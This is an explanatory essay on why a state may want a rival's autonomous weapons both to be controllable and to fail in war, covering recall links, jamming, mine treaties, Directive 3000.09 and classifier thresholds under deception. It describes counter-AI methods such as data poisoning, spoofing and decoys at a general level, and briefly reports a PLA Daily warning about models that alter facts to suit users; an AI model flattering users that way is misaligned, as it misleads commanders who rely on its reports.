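# Wanting a rival's weapons to be safe and wanting them to fail

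## What does a state want from its rival's weapons, and when does that change?

A state wants its rival's weapons to stay idle unless someone with authority orders an attack, because an accidental strike can kill its people and start a war that neither government chose. If the order does come, it wants those weapons to miss. The first interest shaped part of Cold War diplomacy, including the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963 and the agreement on incidents at sea that they signed in 1972. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, traces such steps to a shared wish that any war should begin by decision and not by accident. Camouflage has long served the second interest. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the two interests harder to separate, because in a weapon that finds its own targets, the same software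 may determine both whether it spares a bus and whether it hits a tank.

### A patrol drone on a disputed border

Suppose a state uses an autonomous armed drone to patrol a disputed border. The drone is designed to navigate by satellite, pick out vehicles with a camera and recognition software, and continue its mission if it loses radio contact with its operators. The neighbouring state watches it from across the border.

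In peacetime the neighbour's main worry is an act that nobody ordered. A navigation fault could carry the drone across the line, or the software could classify a road crew as a rocket battery. Drones have already figured in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz, as CNAS notes, and more autonomy could complicate such encounters further. A human patrol leader can work with an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". An autonomous system follows its programming even when its commander would want a soldier in the same position to act differently. That contrast dates from 2021, and language models have since become far better at handling loosely worded instructions, but that ability still falls far short of sound judgment over a contested valley.

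When war breaks out, the owner orders the drone to destroy the neighbour's air-defence radar. The neighbour now wants the drone to get lost or to fire its missile at a plywood dummy. It can try jamming, which drowns out the radio or satellite signals a weapon depends on, or spoofing, which feeds the weapon false signals or appearances so that it computes the wrong position or mistakes the dummy for the radar. Actions that target the AI in particular, by deceiving its sensors or corrupting the data it learned from, are called counter-AI measures.

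Only part of what the neighbour wants has changed, and two definitions help to identify that part. Controllability is the degree to which a weapon acts only when, where and against what its own commanders have ordered, and stops when they tell it to. A fully controllable drone will attack a hospital if its commanders order it to, so controllability does not guarantee good intentions. Combat effectiveness is the chance that a weapon, once ordered to attack, achieves the intended result against an enemy trying to prevent it.

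Designers of nuclear weapons use the phrase "always/never" to mean that a weapon must always work when ordered and never act when not ordered. For the "never", they rely largely on use control, the devices and procedures that block unauthorized use, such as the coded locks known as permissive action links. For the "always", passing tests is not enough, because in war an enemy will try to make the weapon fail. The weapon also needs robustness, the ability of a system to keep performing when conditions differ from those it was built for, including when an enemy changes them on purpose. The opposite of robustness is brittleness, the tendency of performance to collapse as conditions change.

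The *SABER* programme page from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, distinguishes natural change from deliberate manipulation. Much research has gone into natural change, for instance into systems that must cope with surroundings unlike their training data. Deliberate manipulation includes tricks such as patterned patches that defeat image recognition. The neighbour has good reason to want the drone to be robust against fog, but much less reason to want it to be robust against the neighbour's own decoys.

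A failure is harmless if the weapon does nothing, shuts down or falls where it hurts nobody, and harmful if it strikes something its commanders did not order it to strike. The table below shows how the neighbour would regard each combination of order and outcome.

| Order | What the drone does | Peace | Crisis | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order to attack | Works: patrols and holds its fire | Likes | Likes | Likes |
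| No order to attack | Fails harmlessly: shuts down or falls on empty ground | Accepts | Accepts, uneasily | Likes |
| No order to attack | Fails harmfully: strikes anyway | Dislikes | Dislikes most of all | Dislikes, with exceptions |
| Order to attack | Works: destroys the chosen target | No order comes | Dislikes | Dislikes |
| Order to attack | Fails harmlessly: misses and hurts nobody | No order comes | Likes | Likes |
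| Order to attack | Fails harmfully: strikes something else | No order comes | Dislikes | Dislikes, with exceptions |

The lower three rows do not apply in peacetime. "Always" requires the weapons to work when their use is ordered, and nobody is giving that order. A state can therefore want its rival to succeed at both halves of always/never without putting itself at a disadvantage while peace lasts.

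It is during a crisis that a state cares most that its rival's weapons never fire by accident or without orders. CNAS notes that if an autonomous system fires on a country's forces, that country may be unable to tell whether the other government meant the shot as a signal or whether something went wrong. Even a crash on empty ground can cause trouble if the system's owner suspects the other country of causing it. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, proposes a channel between Washington and Beijing meant only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", leaving blame for later. Fighting may also continue for a while after two governments have agreed to end it, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a recall order.

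War turns the neighbour against "always", the requirement that a weapon work when ordered, but the neighbour still largely wants "never", the requirement that it not act without orders. A drone that attacks without orders on the third day of a war may still hit a village that its owner had meant to leave alone. The conflict between the two interests is therefore narrower than it first looks, because the neighbour wants ordered attacks to fail harmlessly.

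A state at war will hardly regret a failure that harms the owner's own troops. Some states might even welcome an embarrassing accident in peacetime, if it led the owner to ground the whole fleet. But the neighbour cannot choose where a malfunctioning drone strikes, and along a shared border its own people are among the likeliest victims. Its preference for "never" is therefore firm for this drone, though it would be weaker for a weapon stationed on the far side of the owner's territory. The danger also extends to countries outside the war, as happened when drones strayed into the Baltic states.

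### States that hold both wants at once

Real governments pursue both aims at the same time, unlike the imagined neighbour, who wanted one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday. As evidence that the United States wants control, Qi cites Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon rule requiring designs that leave commanders and operators appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and a Political Declaration that asks for safeguards against accidents and unintended escalation. China's position papers call for military AI that is safe, reliable, controllable and under human control. In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly stated that humans must retain control over nuclear weapons. Qi finds the two countries' positions compatible in spirit, but in the same essay describes the use of AI at the tactical level as one of the most direct and intense arenas of their competition.

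A government can sign a declaration for appearances, so better evidence that a state wants its rival's weapons to be safe too comes from people whose first concern is that their own side should win. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) supports military adoption of AI but still asks states to strengthen the incentives for robust, secure and controllable systems in other countries as well as at home. He quotes the National Security Commission on AI, whose report was largely about keeping the United States competitive. The commission expected Russia and China to field systems that were less rigorously tested than American ones and possibly unsafe, and it advised impressing on others that such systems could cause unintended escalation.

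An owner's interest in a safe weapon does not guarantee that the weapon will be safe, because militaries accept accidents as part of their work and accept more of them when short of time. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. The condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. If a rich military in peacetime will skip two thirds of such tests, a neighbour cannot simply trust that the drone's owner has tested it properly.

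American defence planners have also seen this weakness as an opportunity. In 2016 the *Summer Study on Autonomy* by the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers, told the Pentagon to speed up its own use of autonomy while preparing to counter that of its adversaries. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quoted Nick Wager, an official at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, who found in autonomy "as much opportunity" as vulnerability. The board's *Counter Autonomy* (2020) set out a full programme. It defined counter autonomy as everything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission, including destroying it, confusing its sensors, poisoning its data, attacking it through cyberspace and causing its human operators to lose trust in it. It urged the United States to protect its own systems from brittleness while finding brittleness in others'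 systems and preparing to exploit it, whereas the commission that Scharre quotes would warn Russia and China about unreliable AI.

In 2020 the board struggled to find programmes with this purpose, apart from the many against drones, which have since grown large. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force wants $580.3 million for research and development in fiscal year 2027. According to Breaking Defense, the Army has asked for $994 million to buy equipment against small drones, up from $596 million the year before. These sums cover all small drones, including those a human steers throughout, so they are better evidence of a wish to defeat drones than of a wish to defeat AI.

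Fewer public programmes target enemy AI as such. The closest is an Air Force research call, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Air Force eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, for techniques "to impose complexity on human and AI agents on the adversary's side" and so shape the adversary's decisions. SABER targets the Pentagon's own AI-enabled ground and air systems, though it is easy to mistake for a programme against enemy AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes it as a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack those systems. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract under the programme.

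SABER is therefore defensive, though a team that learns to fool American drones will presumably learn something about fooling foreign ones. DARPA justifies the programme by noting that researchers have fooled AI systems mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and had access to the model's inner workings, and that those results may not carry over to a battlefield. The same caution applies to counter-AI measures in general.

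Congress has assigned both wants to one committee. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists as Public Law 119-60, provides for an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. According to the legal institute LawAI, the committee is to set policy for the evaluation, governance and risk mitigation of advanced AI. It is also to study where adversaries are heading with the technology and develop counter-AI strategies, as DefenseScoop (2025) described the bill, with a report to Congress due by 31 January 2027. The strategies are meant to defend against adversaries' AI, which may well involve making it fail. Some authors outside government are more blunt. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025)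 argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data from which adversaries' military AI learns, though this is one author's proposal and not evidence that such a programme exists.

Chinese military writing shows the same two aims. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a doctrine of "counter-AI warfare" with three targets. Attacks on data insert corrupted examples, or use coatings and emitters to make one vehicle look like another to radar and heat sensors. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs that make a model search fruitlessly. Attacks on computing power range from strikes on data centres to large amounts of electromagnetic noise that tie up the enemy's processors.

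In one exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds, the Red commander scattered decoy guns and false unit signatures across the range. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at these false targets and gave away its own positions, and it lost more than half of its fire units. The Chinese army ran and scored the exercise itself, so the result is better evidence of what Chinese officers want to be able to do than of what would happen to an American battery. A *People's Daily* article of January 2026, summarised by Chinascope, also describes opponents wasting their fire on decoys.

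The same army also worries about its own AI. Defense One cites warnings in *PLA Daily*, the military newspaper, that commanders may come to depend on AI and amplify its biases. It also cites Lieutenant General He Lei's call to leave decisions over life and death to humans. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* describes another *PLA Daily* article, about models that alter facts to suit their users. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the writings of Chinese experts and found that they were concerned their military's standards and testing were too weak. That finding could alarm an American planner thinking about a border incident but please one thinking about a war.

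A state may have to decide whether to sabotage a rival's weapons or help make them safer long before it knows whether to expect peace or war. To corrupt the data behind a neighbour's drone, it must act before the owner trains the software, most likely in peacetime. The drone may then patrol the border for years with the fault, which was meant for war but could cause the unordered strike that the saboteur fears in peace. If the state instead shares its testing methods to prevent accidents, it may later face a more capable drone. The research organisation RAND compares this effect to good brakes, which let a driver go faster.

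How serious these risks are depends on whether engineers can make a weapon more controllable without making it more effective, and whether an enemy can make it less effective without making it less controllable. A coded lock seems to leave a missile's accuracy unchanged. But an improvement to recognition software may reduce both false positives, where the software mistakes a bus for a tank, and false negatives, where it misses a tank, while a rival wants only the false positives reduced.

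## Can a weapon be made obedient without being made better at fighting?

A nuclear warhead with a coded lock explodes with the same force as one without, so the lock may be an example of control that adds nothing to fighting power. Other control devices act after the weapon has been launched or laid, and many rely on a radio link, a satellite signal or an operator's attention. An enemy can interfere with all of these, so control and performance are harder to separate in war than in design.

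### Locks and human approval

A permissive action link is a coded switch inside a nuclear weapon that interrupts the arming circuits until someone enters the right code. The crew receives that code only after higher authority has approved the weapon's use. Later versions lock up after a few wrong guesses. The switch stops a thief, a mutinous officer or a host country's troops from setting off a warhead they hold. It does not protect against a fire or a plane crash, for which designers add separate safety devices, or against a reckless order that comes with the right code.

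The United States offered to share the lock technology during the Cold War, so American officials apparently saw little danger in others having it. CSET cites the offer as a precedent for giving accident-prevention techniques even to rivals.

The drawback of a lock is that the crew must receive a code before it can launch. An enemy that destroys command posts or cuts their communications could leave the owner unable to fire working weapons. For much of the Cold War the US Navy kept such locks off its submarine missiles, in part because a submerged crew might never receive the code. A lock therefore makes little difference to a force with dependable communications but handicaps one that expects to lose them. It may even help its owner a little by making it less risky to spread warheads among many units, which makes them harder for an enemy to destroy.

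For a conventional drone, the nearest equivalent is human approval before each shot. The drone proposes a target and fires only if an operator checks the picture and agrees. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can recognise and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. On the disputed border, this rule would give the operator a chance to notice that the "rocket battery" is a road crew.

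Waiting for human approval hampers some weapons much more than others. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. A drone hunting a parked truck can easily wait that long, but a ship's last-ditch defensive gun cannot, because a missile at twice the speed of sound covers about 3.4 kilometres in five seconds. The proposal therefore exempts time-critical defences and lets commanders obtain waivers. The group also warns that operators under pressure tend to accept the machine's suggestions, so a short pause may prevent fewer mistakes than its supporters hope.

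Military planners may decide that human control is too slow for attack as well. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and the new text suggests that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both may be accurate, since the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing present practice.

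Requiring human approval can reduce a weapon's performance, but it can also improve it. An operator who can recognise a road crew can sometimes recognise a plywood decoy radar too, and save the owner a missile. The neighbour would be glad that the operator spared the road crew but sorry that the decoy failed.

### Recall links, boundaries and clocks

A recall link is a radio channel through which the operator can cancel an attack after launch. It is meant for orders that were right when given but have since become wrong, for example because a bus has driven up to the target or the two governments have agreed to a ceasefire. While the link works, it takes little away from the weapon's performance, though it adds some equipment and radio emissions that an enemy may detect. It can also improve performance, since an operator who can call off an attack can usually redirect the weapon to a better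 target.

The harder choice is what the weapon should do when it receives no signal. The designer can have it carry on unless it receives an order to stop, or have it stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. The designs behave alike when communications work, but under jamming the first carries on and the second stops.

A geographic limit compares a drone's estimate of its position with a stored map. If the drone reaches the edge of the permitted area, it turns back or does not fire. This addresses the peacetime fear that a navigation error will carry an armed drone over the border, provided that the position estimate is still accurate. In war the limit makes the drone somewhat less effective, because vehicles can escape across the line and an enemy who learns where it runs can put equipment just beyond it.

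Time limits depend less on the outside world. A clock can disable the weapon's trigger after an hour, or the battery that powers the trigger can run down. Either way, the weapon cannot act on a decision that its commander made long ago in different circumstances. If a drone has fuel for two hours, a two-hour limit doesn't reduce what it can do in flight, and it makes the wreck safer. A mine can wait for years, so limiting its life does reduce what it can do. States have written the most exact rules for mines.

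### Mines and torpedoes that must become harmless

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant and fishing vessels after the fighting ended. In response, Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, unless the mines become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them". The convention, which is still in force, also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless when they miss their target.

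These rules mostly take effect once the weapon has stopped being useful. The hour allowed for floating mines was long enough for a fleet to drop them in front of a pursuer. A mine that has broken loose no longer guards the harbour entrance, and a torpedo that has run past its target is a danger to everyone, including the crew that fired it. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank after one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it. The *Tang* would have sunk just as many enemy ships if its torpedoes had become harmless once spent.

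The negotiators asked for less where making a weapon harmless would have made it less useful in war. An anchored mine that stays in place can remain live, and the parties undertook only to do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time. States whose mines did not yet meet the standard promised to convert them as soon as possible, with no deadline. Later technology has also made the torpedo rule harder to apply. If a homing torpedo can turn and search again after its first pass, it is hard to say when it has missed, and shutting it down early would deny its owner a second chance to hit the target.

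Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, applies the same idea to land mines and sets numerical limits. The limits cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter and those that troops lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Manufacturers must build them so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it once an essential part, such as a battery, is permanently exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in a thousand may still function 120 days after being put in place.

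In a field of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore fail to destroy themselves in the first month, but no more than ten may still work after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up may fail in no more than one case in a hundred (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001). The figures show that states thought this degree of control was technically attainable and were willing to accept the military disadvantage. They are standards for design and construction, so they do not establish how mines perform after ten years in a damp store.

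That willingness had limits. The protocol gives no failure rate for scattered anti-vehicle mines, and it requires them to have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible". States could also take up to nine years to make older anti-personnel mines comply.

A self-deactivating mine gives the enemy some advantage, because the enemy can wait for it to expire. If the defender still needs the minefield after a month, it must lay another. But the enemy cannot shorten that time, since the timer and battery are inside the mine and respond to no outside signal. The defender also benefits, because its own troops can later cross the ground. Mines are therefore the best evidence that a weapon can become more controllable without becoming more effective. This seems possible because the self-deactivation mechanism acts mostly after the mine has served its purpose, and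 the enemy has no easy way to set it off early.

### What happens when the enemy sets off the safety device

The problem is worse for an attack drone. Suppose the drone from the disputed border shuts down whenever it loses contact with its operators or can no longer determine its location. This is about as much as the neighbour could ask for in peacetime, but it also lets the neighbour disable the drone in war by jamming its radio link or satellite signal. The owner will notice this fault and have good reason to remove the shutdown.

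Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts much of this reasoning, although it campaigns for tighter human control. The group writes that when an enemy has cut communication links, a platform needs autonomy to continue its mission and goes inert without it. It calls this the strongest operational case for taking humans out of the immediate decision. It also points out that the danger of an unintended attack is greatest in these conditions, because nobody can recall the weapon.

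When an enemy can jam the link to a drone, its owner has to choose between more successful attacks and more reliable recall. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *s* when the link is undisturbed, the enemy blocks the link when it matters with probability *j*, and jamming does no other harm to the weapon. A drone that needs continuing permission then succeeds with probability *s*(1 − *j*), and it stops whenever its owner withdraws permission. A drone that carries on unless it receives a stop order succeeds with probability *s*, but it receives a recall with probability only 1 − *j*. If *s* is 80 per cent and *j* is 50 per cent, the first design succeeds in 40 per cent of attacks. The second succeeds in 80 per cent but misses half of its recall orders.

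Jamming a drone that needs permission to strike is ideal for the neighbour, because the drone fails harmlessly. Jamming a drone that carries on without contact can leave the neighbour worse off than before, because the attack continues and the drone's owner can no longer stop it, even if it wants to. Whether an enemy can make a weapon less effective without also making it less controllable may therefore depend on a design choice the owner's engineers made years earlier.

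Some engineers have already built weapons that can keep operating without contact with an operator. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before diving on its target, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link. The drones Ukraine used to strike Russian airfields in June 2025 could adjust their flight path after losing the pilot's signal. Russia's V2U reportedly needs no operator to select and attack a target.

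The owner of a Switchblade gives up less control than the owner of a V2U. A person chooses the target while the link still works, and if the link then fails, the munition can finish the attack on that target. Jamming at this stage doesn't save the target, and it doesn't leave the software to choose a new one. The owner can no longer change its mind in the last part of the flight, which matters if a bus appears at that moment but may otherwise matter little. This compromise suits short attacks on targets that an operator has already seen, but it is less useful for a drone that must search a valley for several hours.

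#### Authenticated links

One reply to the objection is to secure the link. The owner gives each drone a secret key, and the drone obeys only orders that carry a code computed with that key. A counter or time stamp lets the drone reject a genuine recall order that the enemy has recorded and replayed the next day. These measures largely defeat forged orders to shut down or change target. They also give the neighbour some protection, because a third party would find it harder to hijack the drone and start a war with it.

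Authentication removes the easiest way to exploit a recall link, but the argument about jamming still holds, because a jammer doesn't need the key. Even a drone that accepts only authenticated commands has to do something when it loses contact. Engineers can lower *j* with directional antennas or by switching rapidly between frequencies, but those measures help the owner guide the drone onto its target as much as they help the owner recall it.

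#### Inertial back-up

For geographic limits, the corresponding remedy is inertial navigation. The drone measures its own acceleration and rotation to work out how far it has travelled since its last reliable fix. It uses no outside signal that an enemy could jam. But small errors grow. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration produces a position error of about ½*bt*² after time *t*. If *b* is one thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, the drone is about 18 metres off after one minute and about 1.8 kilometres off after ten.

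A cautious designer can allow for this by making the drone turn back before its growing margin of error reaches the border. This would barely restrict a short patrol far from the border. Closer in, it could leave the drone almost no room to operate, and the owner would want better sensors or a camera that recognises the terrain below. These would keep the drone out of the neighbour's territory in peacetime, but in war they would also guide it to the neighbour's radar when satellite navigation has failed. The solution works technically, but it protects the geographic limit by making the drone better at fighting.

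#### Limits for peacetime only

A more promising reply is to apply the strictest limits only when nobody has ordered an attack. In peacetime the drone could need continuous permission, stay ten kilometres from the border and go home when it loses its satellite signal. When war broke out, its owner would lift those limits, much as the right code lifts the lock on a warhead. An enemy who triggers the shutdown in peacetime spoils a patrol, which is rarely decisive. The neighbour gets most of the safety it wants while peace lasts, and in war the owner has a drone that jamming no longer sends home.

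The weak point is the changeover from peacetime to wartime settings. A neighbour that plans a surprise attack could jam the patrols an hour beforehand and meet no drones when its troops cross. The owner may therefore want to lift the limits during a crisis, which is when the neighbour most wants them in place. If the neighbour learns that the owner has lifted them across the whole fleet, it may suspect an attack. But it may be unable to tell, because the limits are software settings and the drones look the same from across the border whether they are on or off. Peacetime limits also do not stop a drone from hitting a village by mistake once war has begun.

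These difficulties make the arrangement less valuable but not worthless. In war, a state can lift the rule that sends the drone home when its link fails, while keeping a time limit and a ban on choosing new targets. The more a limit relies on an internal clock or a decision made before launch, the harder it is for an enemy to exploit.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons must also address what a weapon should do under interference. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. An updated version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, by 3 September, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*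 (2026). On 13 August the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the Pentagon's newer name, still showed the 2023 text. It is unclear whether the update has appeared since.

The 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than human approval for every shot. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the situation. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt. The directive also excludes mines, the weapons with the most precise treaty rules on self-deactivation.

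The directive sets time and geographic limits in general terms. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area that match its commanders' intentions, and if it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or obtain further input from an operator. Jamming may put the operator out of reach, in which case the weapon must terminate the engagement. But this rule applies only to a weapon that cannot stay within its limits. A drone with a good clock and good inertial navigation could lose its link, continue the attack and still comply. The directive therefore gives the owner a reason to invest in equipment that the neighbour would rather the drone did not have in war.

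The same list of requirements covers both safety and resistance to the enemy. Along with limits on time and area, it requires weapons to function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A later clause on monitoring combines the two, requiring enough confidence that a system will "continue to avoid unintended engagements and resist interference by unauthorized parties".

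The pairing makes sense for an owner. A drone with a false idea of its position may strike the owner's troops or a village, so resisting spoofing is part of avoiding unordered attacks. But the same resistance is bad for the neighbour, because it keeps the drone on course for the radar. The directive's glossary has no separate category for the outcome the neighbour hopes for. It counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of "failure", and defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. Read literally, that definition covers a missile wasted on a plywood decoy as well as one that hits a bus.

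The glossary also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. In always/never terms, the Department of Defense will not give up "always" to get more "never".

Reprogramming shows how closely obedience and fighting ability are tied. Before a system is fielded, reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Suppose the drone keeps mistaking school buses for missile carriers. The engineers collect new pictures, adjust the software and send it back to the units. They would follow much the same procedure if the neighbour had found a paint pattern that hid its real missile carriers. A rival cannot easily support quick fixes for the first problem while hoping the second is fixed slowly. Better target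 recognition raises the same difficulty on a larger scale.

The newer American texts still combine controllability with robustness. NSPM-11 defines the two separately, but its policy section requires military AI to have both. It also directs agencies to ensure that no adversary or commercial company can disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Under this policy, an off switch is acceptable only if nobody else can use it, so a drone that goes home whenever an enemy jams its link would be hard to justify.

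In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would put much of this into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), autonomous weapons would need methods for intervention or termination and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. In nearly the same words as the directive, the bill would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to ensure that the weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Testing a weapon against a clever opponent is slow and expensive, so a smaller office might find it easier to confirm that a weapon has a stop button than to test how an enemy could exploit it.

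The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 military AI projects about how the Pentagon follows its 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is separate from Directive 3000.09. Officials from three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, an owner may not learn that an enemy has found a way to trigger a shutdown or defeat a recall until a weapon fails in use.

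## Does better target recognition make a rival's weapon safer, deadlier or both?

Better target recognition seems to improve both safety and fighting power for a weapon's owner. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, in *Policy Roundtable*, a 2020 collection of essays, even call safety "another way of saying effectiveness". They reason that brittle software causes accidents and is also easy for an enemy to fool. The neighbour across the disputed border would like the drone to be safe but ineffective, so that it spares every bus and misses every tank. Whether that is possible depends on how recognition software makes its mistakes.

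### Why a learned classifier errs

Engineers train modern recognition software on thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing in a definition of a tank. A training procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, producing a learned classifier. Training rewards any pattern that helps to match the labels, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with tanks.

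Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, describes a classifier that must distinguish wolves from huskies. If most of the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow and most of the huskies do not, the classifier can do well by detecting snow. It will then mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. A programmer would find no faulty line in the code, because the software is using a pattern that worked on the training pictures. A drone trained on pictures of tanks in mud and buses on tarmac could similarly mistake a bus on a farm track for a tank.

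Even a change of angle can make a classifier misidentify an object. In the collection that Horowitz and colleagues introduced, the engineer Missy Cummings shows a classifier misidentifying a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck in unusual poses. Its answers included a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, but unfamiliar surroundings still cause errors. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists among the risks of military AI a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert.

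### Moving the threshold and separating the scores

A classifier usually gives each object a score, and the designer chooses a threshold above which the weapon treats the object as a target. In signal detection theory, which grew partly out of work on radar, a real target that scores above the threshold is a hit, and a non-target that does so is a false alarm, or false positive.

The following example is hypothetical. Buses score 0 on average and tanks score 2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the averages are *d* = 2 standard deviations apart. If *c* is the threshold and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, the drone hits a share Φ(*d* − *c*) of the tanks and attacks a share Φ(−*c*) of the buses. The last column of the table applies these rates to a valley with 100 tanks and 1,000 buses.

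| Separation | Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% | 84 tanks, 159 buses |
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 tanks, 23 buses |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 2.3% | 84 tanks, 23 buses |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 16% | 98 tanks, 159 buses |

The neighbour would most like the owner to keep the separation at 2 and raise the threshold from 1 to 2, which would spare 136 buses and 34 tanks. The owner would rather pay for better software that raises the separation to 3, because it could then spare as many buses without hitting fewer tanks.

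The neighbour's view of the better software depends on what the threshold was before. If it was 1 and the owner raises it to 2 along with the upgrade, the neighbour loses far fewer buses and no more tanks than before. If the threshold was already 2, the neighbour loses 34 more tanks after the upgrade and no fewer buses.

An owner whose priorities stay the same would normally use better recognition both to hit more tanks and to spare more buses. Its best threshold is *d*/2 + ln(*k*)/*d*, where *d* is the separation and *k* is the total weight it puts on sparing the buses divided by the total weight it puts on hitting the tanks. If *k* is about 7.4 and the separation is 2, the best threshold is 2. If the separation rises to 3 and *k* stays the same, the best threshold rises to about 2.2, hits rise from 50 to 80 per cent, and false alarms fall from 2.3 to 1.5 per cent. The upgrade therefore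 makes the drone both safer and deadlier, though most of the gain goes into hitting tanks.

War changes *k*. A desperate owner might let it fall to 1, which in this valley means counting one tank as worth ten buses. With the better software, the threshold would fall to 1.5, and the drone would hit 93 per cent of the tanks and 6.7 per cent of the buses. The old software would hit fewer tanks and more buses under the same priorities. But the owner would still hit nearly three times as many buses as it did with the old software when it was being careful.

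The neighbour therefore can't rely on a high threshold, because the owner can lower it in minutes, perhaps with one message to the whole fleet. Improving separation takes new pictures, better sensors or a different model. The owner keeps any improvement and can decide later what to use it for, even if the neighbour provided it to protect its own buses.

### How deception changes the two errors

Deception works by changing the scores. Suppose the neighbour hides its tanks and this lowers their average score from 2 to 1. With the threshold at 1, the drone's hits fall from 84 to 50 per cent, while false alarms stay at 16 per cent. If a trick instead raises the average score of buses from 0 to 1, the drone hits as many tanks as before but attacks half of the buses. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024) likewise distinguishes hiding one's own forces from making civilians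 or friendly troops look like targets.

False alarms can defeat a system that detects real targets well. In the late 1960s, the US operation Igloo White scattered sensors through the jungle to detect North Vietnamese troops and supplies and send bombers after them. In an essay for the collection by Horowitz and colleagues, Rebecca Slayton writes that the North Vietnamese used empty trucks and animals to set the sensors off. She counts this among the reasons the operation was an expensive failure. The sensors were reacting to real trucks and animals, so a test of whether they could detect a truck would not have exposed the weakness.

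The owner's reaction to deception can turn a harmless failure into a harmful one. Hiding tanks endangers nobody by itself, but an owner that wants its 84 per cent hit rate back can lower the threshold to 0, so that the drone fires on weaker evidence. The drone will then attack half of the buses. A careful owner would accept fewer hits instead, and the neighbour has to guess which kind of owner it faces before it puts out the nets.

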